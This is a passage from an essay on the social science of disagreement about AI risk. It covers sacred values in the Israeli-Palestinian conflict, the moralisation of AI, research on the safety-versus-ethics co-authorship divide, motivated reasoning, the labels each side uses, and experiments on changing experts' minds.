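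These results come from students and internet volunteers who had little at stake. The strongest evidence that some people really refuse to trade comes from a violent conflict.

### When a better offer makes things worse

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran experiments within surveys of 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer. The researchers used the term "moral absolutists" for those who also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify these compromises. Moral absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees.

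Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal. A random third read a basic version, another third read the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a concession by the other side over one of its own sacred values. Each group considered two deals, including these:

| Group | Basic deal | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
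| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |

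Adding the material benefit made people who were not absolutists less angry about the deal and less supportive of violence against it, as an economist would expect. But it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, even when the benefit was a life free from the threat of violence rather than money.

The symbolic concession made absolutists less hostile. Among students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Halving the odds turns a probability of 50 percent into 33 percent. Among settlers, it cut the odds of strong support for a violent response by three quarters, and among refugees it roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at a suicide attack. Participants' confidence that the deal would succeed did not noticeably rise, so the concession does not seem to have worked by making peace look more achievable.

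The experiment has limits. The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers used one-tailed statistical tests, which make it easier to confirm an effect in the predicted direction. They assigned the deals at random but could not assign people to be absolutists, so absolutists may have differed in other ways, such as distrusting the other side more. Some of the "symbolic" concessions also had practical value. A settler might welcome an end to Palestinian claims as a gain in security, although under the basic deal Israel would already take in no refugees.

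Leaders responded somewhat differently from the public. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes interviews with Israeli and Palestinian leaders in early 2007. Like the people they represented, the leaders rejected offers of material incentives alone and took symbolic concessions seriously, but they treated a symbolic concession only as a way to start bargaining over material terms. Musa Abu Marzouk of Hamas thought an apology was important "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, said recognition would have to be sincere and wanted border changes to protect an airport from missiles. If policymakers in the AI dispute behave similarly, they may want respect for their principles first and then a practical deal.

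### The moralisation of AI

The most direct evidence on moral conviction about AI comes from research on the public. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and other psychologists, reports four studies of whether people oppose AI for moral or practical reasons.

The team began with 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was about as moralised as vaccines and genetically modified organisms (GMOs), two technologies with long histories of moral opposition. But a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts AI above both. The moralisation of AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Headlines are evidence about journalism, however, and editors may choose moral language because it attracts readers.

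The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Few people opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. An earlier version of the paper, summarised on Sciety, found this pattern among opponents of AI art, companions and legal tools, three of the four uses it covered.

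That finding applies only to people who oppose a use of AI. If, for illustration, 20 percent of the public opposed it and 60 percent of those opponents would not change their minds, that group would make up 12 percent of the public.

The team also found that people who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others, and a statistical model with a single underlying factor explained the answers best. If each objection had come from a separate practical concern, such as artists' incomes for AI art or errors and fairness for legal AI, attitudes to the different uses would have varied fairly independently. The researchers interpret the pattern as a general moral feeling about AI that people later justify with specific arguments.

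The single factor fits that interpretation but does not prove it. Distrust of technology companies could also make someone object to every use of AI, and a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the feeling or the arguments came first. Baron and Leshner's results are another reason for caution, because someone who says no benefit would change their mind might still change it when faced with a specific one.

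In the fourth study, people who had taken the earlier surveys did a grading task in which using AI could benefit them. Those whose moralisation scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42 percent less. This suggests that people meant their survey answers, since they gave up a possible benefit to avoid AI. But avoiding a tool does not show that someone would refuse every political compromise about it.

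The survey asked members of the public about everyday uses of AI, such as art and companionship, and not about extinction, open weights or licences for frontier models. Someone can find AI companions repugnant without having an opinion about whether a superintelligence would escape control, and a safety researcher who fears extinction can still be happy to use a chatbot.

### When refusing to weigh consequences is reasonable

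The researchers treat insensitivity to consequences as a sign of moral conviction, but this insensitivity is not necessarily a mistake. Most people would not reconsider their opposition to slavery if a study showed that slavery increased economic output. Likewise, someone who thinks an AI company trained its image generator on stolen work can object to the theft no matter how good the pictures are.

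Philosophers have defended such refusals in several ways. Elizabeth Anderson, whom Baron and Leshner quote, argues that some goods, such as endangered species, are unique and irreplaceable, and that cost-benefit analysis wrongly treats them as exchangeable. Another defence is that putting a price on something can destroy it. On this view, a person who would sell a friendship for the right sum does not really have a friend. Even someone who cares only about consequences may adopt an absolute rule, because people are bad at recognising real exceptions. Terrorists usually believe that their cause is a real exception, and they are almost always wrong. For the same reason, a government might ban machines from deciding to kill, without claiming that such a decision could never be right.

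Critics of absolute rules argue that they can hide serious harm. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* points out that a sacred value lets its holder skip a difficult comparison and feel righteous about it. If a ban on medical AI would lead to thousands of avoidable deaths, its supporters should at least know that. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, but questions whether it is, given what researchers know about AI and about how people moralise. Inzlicht is less neutral. In his introduction to another of her essays, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he calls AI "normal technology" despite "all the hype and doom". Readers who disagree may find moral opposition to AI less puzzling than he does.

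### "No acceptable risk of extinction"

Human survival is the most obvious candidate for a sacred value in the expert dispute. Some people say that no risk of extinction from AI is acceptable. They may refuse to trade survival for anything, or they may have weighed the risks against the benefits and given extinction great weight.

Suppose a new AI system would save 10 million lives but might cause extinction, and that someone counts extinction as the loss of 8 billion lives. They should accept the system only if the probability *p* satisfies

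*p* × 8 billion < 10 million

which means *p* must be below 0.125 percent. Someone else also counts future generations and so treats the loss as a thousand times greater. Their limit is 0.000125 percent, or 1 in 800,000. Both would reject a 1 percent risk, and in ordinary conversation both might call any risk unacceptable. But both would accept a risk of 1 in 10 million. A person for whom survival is strictly sacred would reject that too, even if the system would save a billion lives.

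Better safeguards lower *p*, so they might persuade the people who calculate. The strict refuser would accept only a guarantee of zero risk, which no developer can give.

Strict refusal is also hard to apply consistently. Humanity already faces some risk of extinction from pandemics and asteroids, and AI might reduce it. If so, both building advanced AI and not building it carry some risk. Someone who puts survival above everything else would then need forecasts to choose the option with the lower risk. To reject AI regardless of the forecasts, they would need a rule about actions, such as one against gambling with other people's lives without their consent. Such a rule is much closer to what Baron and Spranca meant by a protected value.

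A high estimate of the risk does not show whether a person is calculating if the gamble is worth taking or refusing to take part in any such gamble. Elon Musk founded an AI company despite his own warnings, which fits a calculation that the benefits are large, or that a careful competitor makes the outcome safer, but not a refusal.

### Other candidates in the expert dispute

Freedom to share software, human dignity and national primacy are also possible sacred values. For each, a question could help separate a refusal to trade from a large weight:

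| Candidate | A question that would test it |
|---|---|
| Human survival | Would you accept a 1 in 10 million risk of extinction from an AI that cured most cancers? |
| Freedom to share software | Would you withhold a model's weights if publishing them would certainly lead to thousands of deaths? |
| Human dignity | Would you let a machine decide whom to kill in war if it killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do? |
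| National primacy | Would you accept Chinese parity in AI if a verified treaty halved the risk of catastrophe? |

The best evidence on freedom to share comes from open-source developers. For the 2022 paper *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, David Widder and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes. The developers appealed to the principle that anyone may use free software for any purpose, which limited how responsible they felt for what users did with it. That sounds like a rule about actions, but they also thought the technology would spread whatever they did, which is a prediction about consequences. The interviews do not show whether anyone would have kept to the principle if withholding the code would clearly have prevented serious harm. Many defenders of open weights also rely on practical arguments about security and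 competition, which someone with a sacred value would not need.

Opposition to autonomous weapons is a plausible example of people treating human dignity as a sacred value. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of the public in nine countries, asked whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. The questions were meant to separate objections of principle from worries about accidents or escalation. But agreeing with them meets only part of the test for a sacred value. The researchers acknowledge that they would have needed questions that varied the weapons' performance and the harm to civilians to study opposition that depends on results. Some people who agree that machines should never make these decisions might change their answer if the machines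 made fewer mistakes.

National primacy can become a sacred value, even in technology. *Sacred Conflicts* (The Dish, 2012) quotes Atran, who reports that material incentives backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, an issue that had no religious meaning at first. Some American and Chinese officials may feel the same way about leadership in AI. If so, offering trade concessions for a slowdown could make agreement harder, whereas publicly recognizing the other country's standing might help. Other officials see primacy as a means of protection against an authoritarian rival that they expect to misuse AI, so they could change their minds if a treaty removed that danger.

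One person can hold several of these values, which can conflict. Someone who treats both survival and free sharing as sacred would have to choose between them if a model could help build a biological weapon. Baron and Leshner's results suggest that most people would eventually choose, though many would first try to deny that the conflict was real.

### Moral framing and reframing

Moral framing presents an issue as a question of right and wrong, and different frames can make the same policy look like a different kind of trade-off. Jacob Coxon's accusation that AI companies are gambling with people's lives suggested a taboo trade-off of lives for profit. The accelerationist argument that delay also leads to deaths presents the choice as tragic, with lives at stake on both sides. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents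 it as tragic or routine, which gives both camps a reason to dispute how the choice is described before they debate the numbers.

Reframing has less effect if it only changes how the outcomes are worded. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, participants made choices about environmental problems described in terms of either gains or losses. The wording strongly influenced people with few protected values and did not influence those with strong ones. People with strong protected values were also more likely to feel obliged to act than forbidden to. A sacred value can therefore support building AI as well as restraining it, for example if someone believes they have a duty to cure disease.

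Moral reframing is a more specific technique, in which a speaker argues for a policy by appealing to the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's own. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it on Americans. In 2013 they found that liberals saw the environment in moral terms more than conservatives did, and that most environmental messages stressed harm and care. When messages about contaminated water and air presented environmental protection as a matter of purity, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' attitudes largely disappeared. In 2015 they reported that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about equality. Liberals supported military spending more when told that the armed forces help poor people and minorities to advance.

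People seldom appeal to the other side's values unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, most appealed to fairness and equality, and only about one in ten used values that conservatives tend to stress more. Conservatives writing for liberals were no better at appealing to their readers' values.

In principle, an advocate of compulsory testing for frontier models could tell conservatives that it protects the country from hostile states, and tell libertarians that nobody may impose a lethal risk on others without consent. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders already demand restrictions based on different values, but their alliance does not show that either argument persuaded anyone. Feinberg and Willer's experiments did not involve AI, and a message that works for a familiar issue like marriage may not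 work for a licence that few voters have heard of.

A proper test would randomly assign people to read a standard or a reframed argument for the same AI law and check weeks later whether any difference had lasted. Even if reframing worked on voters, it might not work on researchers, who know the counterarguments, or on legislators, who must also answer to their party. Audiences can also reject a message that seems insincere. According to Atran and Axelrod, for example, many people in the Arab world dismissed the American apology for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because it blamed a few soldiers.

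### What is missing for experts

The evidence about AI experts mostly suggests that moral conviction is not the main source of their disagreements. Koçak and colleagues traced few of the disagreements over existential risk among the podcast guests they studied to values. Some participants in the adversarial collaboration revised their forecasts in response to news, although people can revise a probability without changing what they consider morally permissible.

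Moral conviction could still influence those forecasts. People tend to experience their moral convictions as objective facts, so an expert may state one as a claim about how the world works. A person who thinks it is wrong to create a machine successor to humanity may be unusually receptive to arguments that such a machine would be dangerous, while an engineer who believes knowledge should be free may find the same arguments unusually weak. Both would sincerely describe their disagreement as one about evidence. This is only a possibility, and it would be unfair to attribute a forecast to hidden moral feelings just because one disagrees with it.

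Surveys of forecasts and preferences, such as the one by AI Impacts, cannot show whether respondents treat a policy position as a sacred value. Researchers would also need to ask how far respondents' views on a particular policy, such as a ban on superintelligence or on publishing weights, rest on their core moral beliefs. They could then vary the policy's stated risks and benefits and see who changed their answer. Surveying the same respondents again after an event like the Hugging Face break-in would show whether those with stronger moral convictions were slower to respond to new evidence.

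The best available evidence on policymakers is even more indirect, because it comes from Atran and Axelrod's interviews with leaders in a conflict over land. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a ban on superintelligence, perhaps because he refuses to take any risk of extinction, has calculated that the risk is too high, or thinks voters like the idea. His response to an offer of strong testing and outside audits in return for dropping the ban would be better evidence of his reasons than the bill itself. If he would accept, he is bargaining over a risk. He may be defending a sacred value if he would reject any such exchange and resent the suggestion.

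## Separate research communities, group labels and trust in peers

Researchers who share a forecast or a moral conviction often also share conferences, funders and friends. Those who seldom work with people who disagree with them have fewer chances to discover their mistakes and can more easily believe the worst about the other side. The AI safety and AI ethics communities are good places to look for this separation because their members' published papers show who works with whom.

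### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used that record to measure the divide. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 phrases, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics. A language model then discarded those that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

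The phrases also determined each paper's camp. The 2,874 papers that matched only safety phrases counted as safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics phrases counted as ethics, and the other 609 counted as mixed. Each author's label depended on all of their papers together.

Roytburg and Miller then linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one camp. The camps are similar in size, so about half would have been if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp. The study also compared the result with two kinds of null model, or randomized network. One shuffled the camp labels among authors, and the other rewired the links but kept each person's number of collaborators. This much separation arose by chance less than one time in a hundred.

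However, some of the separation comes from the method. A safety paper goes on the record of everyone who co-wrote it, so co-authors in any field tend to get the same label. Someone with only safety papers cannot have written with someone who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would be on both records. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, which makes the real network look more divided by comparison. A fairer test would apply the same procedure to two topics with no history of conflict, such as image recognition and translation, to see whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

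The collaborations that crossed the divide must therefore involve people who have worked on both subjects. These people make up 51 percent of the authors in the network, and each seems to have been counted on the side they leaned towards. So the figure of 83.1 percent does not mean that four in five collaborations are between people who work on only one subject.

The study's other main finding is that the two communities depend on a few well-connected people. For each pair of one safety and one ethics researcher, Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between them, and counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected authors:

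| Chains that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The real network is only slightly more dependent on these people than the one with shuffled labels. So most of the dependence has little to do with safety and ethics, and probably arises because a few senior researchers write papers with many people. But when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7 percent.

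The separation also looks smaller when measured by the distance between people. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, below the 21.5 percent expected by chance. But they connect only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

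The choice of phrases may have influenced all these results. In a check against hand-labelled papers, the safety phrases matched 41 percent of the papers that did not belong, and the ethics phrases matched 56 percent. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the phrases still determined which camp each remaining paper was assigned to. For example, "misinformation" counted as ethics and "jailbreaking" as safety, although a paper on either topic could come from either community.

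Co-authorship also doesn't measure hostility. Two people may never write together because they work on different problems in different departments, yet they may still read and respect each other's work. Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured active collaboration and not the exchange of ideas, but they still conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, which their data cannot establish. Citations would show whether the communities read each other's work, and an experiment in which reviewers from each community judged the same paper under different authors' names would show whether they treat each other fairly.

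### Does extinction distract from present harms?

One argument between the communities is about attention. Extinction is a dramatic subject that attracts a lot of money, talent and legislators' time. Many AI ethics researchers argue that this leaves less for addressing bias, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes. The people who suffer those harms, often members of marginalised groups, have to wait while others prepare for a danger that may never arrive. Some critics add that the delay suits AI companies, because a debate about future machines draws scrutiny away from the products they sell now.

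Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had already raised this worry. It became more prominent in 2023, when AI scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction risk. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which disagrees with the critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked people to stop talking about a future doomsday.

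Some engineers have the opposite complaint, that ethics research produces recommendations too vague to implement, such as demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" that don't specify what to change in a model. This is sometimes fair, but ethics researchers have developed numerical tests of fairness and methods for auditing algorithms. If the problem is how a police force uses a system, changing the code would not help, and the remedy may be a law or a decision not to use the system. Safety research has a similar difficulty, because "aligned with human values" is not a specification either. Roytburg and Miller note that critics accuse the field of "safetywashing" when it treats benchmark scores as a substitute for deciding which values a model should follow.

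In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a prediction of the distraction argument through three experiments with 10,800 members of the public, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks.

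The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they thought the impact of such harms would be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale, as the distraction argument predicts. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

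A safety-minded LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but its author was angry that Hoes had announced the result with the phrase "sci-fi doom". The announcement from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, was more careful. It quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

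The careful version is the right one, because people can rate two dangers at nine out of ten without choosing between them. A foundation that gives an extra $1 million to research on loss of control has $1 million less for everything else, and a legislature may have time for only one AI bill in a session. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants were not funders or policymakers.

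The evidence on funding and policy from 2023, when interest in extinction surged, is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. The Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, about 65 percent more per year than its previous grant. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk. The organisers argued that existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. None of this shows what funders and governments would have done without the talk of extinction. Finding out would require comparing similar funders or committees that heard the warnings at different times.

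Calling existential risk a "distraction" also assumes an answer to the main dispute, which is how likely AI is to kill everyone. Moving some attention to that danger is sensible if the chance is serious, but any attention is wasted if the chance is negligible. So two people could agree on how much money had moved from one cause to the other and still disagree about whether it was a distraction.

### Identity and the judgement of evidence

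Members of separate communities may also judge the same evidence differently. Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. Yale law professor Dan Kahan did much of the early research on it, studying American adults. In one study, reported by UPI (2010), people were much more likely to regard a scientist with elite credentials as an expert if the scientist's position matched their cultural values.

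A better-known experiment from 2013 tested whether skill with numbers protects people from this bias. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results and asked what it showed. For some people the table was about a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were misleading at first glance. Suppose, for example, that 225 of 300 people who used a cream got better, as did 105 of 125 people who did not use it. The cream may look effective because more users got better, but the recovery rate was higher among non-users, at 84 percent compared with 75 percent.

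People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question than people who were bad with numbers, but they were more divided along political lines on the gun ban question. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suits their side. They also explained why this could make sense for an individual. One voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on policy, but a voter who disagrees with their group can lose the trust of friends, or even a job. They stressed that few factual questions become signs of group membership in this way.

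Later research supports only part of this. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, and most of this gap remained after the researchers accounted for people's existing beliefs about the topic. But skill with numbers helped people equally whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, the bias appeared clearly only among the less skilled. The researchers list one earlier replication that succeeded, six that failed and three with mixed results.

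Researchers also disagree about what happens when people learn that most scientists agree. Kahan's theory predicted that people would become more divided. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, a reply to Kahan's criticism, van der Linden (2017) argues that this prediction has largely failed.

Group identity seems to influence how people read evidence, but the effect does not seem to be stronger in cleverer people. This weakens the claim that brilliant people on the other side of the AI debate are better than others at fooling themselves.

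These studies tested members of the public on familiar political issues. The nearest evidence on experts comes from law. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public legal problems designed to provoke political bias. The public split along cultural lines, and the students did too, though a little less, while the judges and lawyers did not. But the judges were as divided as the other participants on climate change and marijuana, so their training prevented this bias only in legal work.

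By analogy, AI researchers may judge an experiment on a language model fairly even if they dislike its conclusion. They may be less fair when they forecast how governments, economies and weapons will change over a century, which is outside their job. Judges also share a method for reading statutes, while the two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk disagreed about how much weight a theoretical argument deserves.

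### What the labels claim

People in the dispute often use labels that describe an opponent's character or motives as well as their opinion. "Doomer" suggests someone who is certain of catastrophe, perhaps by temperament, but many of the people called doomers are not certain. Even the median member of the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration thought existential catastrophe unlikely. The Dossier uses the word to mean people who want to control AI themselves, and applies it both to campaigners who want development to stop and to Anthropic, which is developing AI as fast as its competitors.

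Calling people who warn about AI a "cult" accuses them of following their group instead of the evidence. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 Washington Post article in which critics said that such warnings "sound closer to a religion than research". The accusation could be true of only some of these people, and their conclusion could be right even if they do follow their group.

Many people, by contrast, chose the name "accelerationist" for themselves. Critics who use it as an accusation imply that someone does not care who gets hurt. Accelerationists make moral accusations too. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, summarises Marc Andreessen's view as being that those who push for delay have the blood of sick children on their hands. The label fits poorly when critics apply it to anyone who opposes a particular bill, since a person can want strict rules and still think that bill would fail.

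The most elaborate label is "TESCREAL", which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined in 2023. It stands for seven movements: transhumanism (improving humans through technology), extropianism and cosmism (settling space and creating new kinds of minds), singularitarianism (expecting superhuman intelligence fairly soon), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why companies want to build AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces their paper, traces much of the motivation to a moral outlook with roots in eugenics. Torres argues that this outlook is dangerous because someone who expects a future paradise with trillions of people could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today.

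Brennan agrees that the label describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that human minds are not unique, that the world will soon become very strange and that intelligent life should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both seem like liberal democrats to a medieval peasant. Both outsiders and people inside the argument can miss these shared assumptions.

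Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* similarly argues that Torres misses how much longtermists differ. Brennan adds that Torres has found little evidence of people acting on philosophers' disturbing thought experiments, and that large effective altruist funders support work for people alive today as well as for the future.

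Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is factual, since anyone who expected AI to cause extinction within 30 years would worry about it whatever their philosophy. This goes too far, because when the risk is very small, the decision to act on it can depend on whether someone counts the interests of future generations.

The origin of an idea is weak evidence about whether it is true. If some early transhumanists had ugly beliefs about heredity, that would be a good reason to examine what their successors want AI to do, but it would not change how hard a model is to switch off.

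### Funders, employers and friends

The two communities also have different funders. Foundations associated with effective altruism pay for much of the safety research, while the Ford and MacArthur foundations have supported several of the best-known ethics groups. Effective altruism also brings people into the field through 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that decided in 2025 to focus on helping people work on the transition to AGI. A graduate who takes that advice may apply to a fellowship with a similar funder, make friends there and later join an AI company where some of those friends already work.

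Funding can produce agreement without anyone acting in bad faith. A funder with limited information will tend to support people whose reasoning seems sound, and people who find existential risk from AI implausible will seldom apply. The same happens at a foundation concerned with civil rights.

Shared ties affect how much agreement among experts is worth as evidence. Suppose that AI has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous in some specific way, and that an expert is twice as likely to warn about it if the danger is real. If ten experts give that warning independently, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability goes from 1 percent to about 91 percent. If nine of them are relying on the tenth, the odds only double, and the probability is about 2 percent. Real communities are somewhere in between. The same calculation applies to sceptics who all learned their scepticism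 from the same few teachers.

Ties can also make it harder to dissent. In *Democratising Risk*, two researchers describe showing effective altruists their critique of existential-risk studies before publication. They say that a warm welcome was "certainly not our experience", although the movement prides itself on inviting criticism. A prominent effective altruist responded by offering to fund more critical work. This account shows that some people felt pressure, but not how many others changed or hid their views because of it.

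### Why colleagues agree

Colleagues might agree because people join groups they already agree with, because they learn from peers they trust, or because they conform to avoid disapproval. If people mostly select their group, an outsider can learn little from the group's agreement about how membership affects them. If they learn from peers, the agreement may reflect good arguments that outsiders have not heard. If they conform, they may have a lot of doubt that they don't express.

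Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Views before joining | Views after joining | Anonymous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People join groups they agree with | Already close to the group's | Change little | Same as public ones |
| They learn from trusted peers | Further from the group's | Change when they meet new evidence or arguments | Same as public ones |
| They conform | Further from the group's | Change even without new reasons | Show more dissent |

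A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Field's finding that safety researchers are far more worried than other researchers fits all of them. Surveying students before they choose a field and again a few years later would help. A better test would be for a fellowship with more good applicants than places to award its last places by lottery. The winners and losers would start with similar views on average, so any later difference would have to come from the fellowship and its consequences.

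Distinguishing learning from conformity is harder. Comparing signed and anonymous answers would reveal people who hide their doubts, but not those who have sincerely adopted the group's view to fit in, which is what Kahan's theory describes. An experiment could give researchers the same result and vary whether it seemed to come from their own camp or the other one. But participants might have good reason to trust the other camp's results less if that camp had often been wrong, so the result would need to be one they could check for themselves, like the table about skin cream.

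Participants in the adversarial collaboration expected to follow experts they trusted, probably because such experts would have new evidence. This hints at learning rather than conformity, though people may not recognise conformity in themselves. Language researchers greatly overestimated their peers' belief in scaling, so those who conform may be adopting a view that few of their colleagues hold.

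### How far opinions come in packages

In a fully sorted field, everyone who feared extinction would also oppose open weights and support strict regulation. Suppose that 40 percent of researchers feared extinction and 40 percent supported licences for frontier models. If the two opinions were unrelated, 16 percent of researchers would hold both, compared with 40 percent if the field were fully sorted. Surveyors could find where the field lies between those figures by asking the same people about risk, release and regulation.

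The limited evidence, including Field's clusters, suggests that researchers are only loosely sorted into separate communities. Half of the repeat authors in Roytburg and Miller's network have used the vocabulary of both safety and ethics. Hoes and Gilardi found that the public's ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups, but this doesn't mean the two concerns are opposed, since one person can have both.

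Policy views are even harder to predict from a person's community. Dario Amodei opposes a ban on open weights although he fears catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support transparency rules although they reject the extinction warnings. Yudkowsky and Andreessen have similar beliefs about the future but want opposite policies.

Torres regards Yudkowsky's worldview as dangerous, and has criticised him for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that build forbidden AI. But Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky than to most people in either community on whether companies should be building these systems at all. Brennan doubts that anyone could enforce a moratorium without some threat of force, and accuses Torres of a lack of "intellectual honesty" about its downsides.

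## What changes minds: reading, debate, joint research and incidents

If researchers disagree partly because they seldom hear the other side, hearing it should bring some of their views closer together. The easiest way to test this is to give them the other side's arguments to read.

### Five minutes of reading

Field included such a test in the survey of 111 AI experts. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a passage that took less than five minutes, and rated the statements again. Software chose each person's passage at random from four:

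- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, summarises the worry that AI will pursue the wrong goals;
- part of Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies;
- part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future;
- a WIRED article on preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison.

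None of the passages changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. After reading them, respondents agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. But respondents reacted to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the WIRED article, so some of the small shift may have come from answering the same questions twice. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four, but it did not clearly change their opinions more than the others did.

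Field suggests that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them, but the experiment was probably too small to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If people's changes on a five-point statement had a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the true difference between two groups of 22 would have to be about 0.6 points for the experiment to have a four in five chance of detecting it. It would probably have missed a shift of a quarter of a point, which would be remarkable for five minutes of reading. Field also did not contact respondents later, so even a clear change might have faded within days.

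Respondents' written comments suggest why the passages failed. One respondent dismissed a text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. These readers wanted a different kind of evidence, so a longer passage of the same kind might not have helped.

### An evening at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 seemed to have more effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book about superintelligence he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will understand human values better. The audience asked questions at the end.

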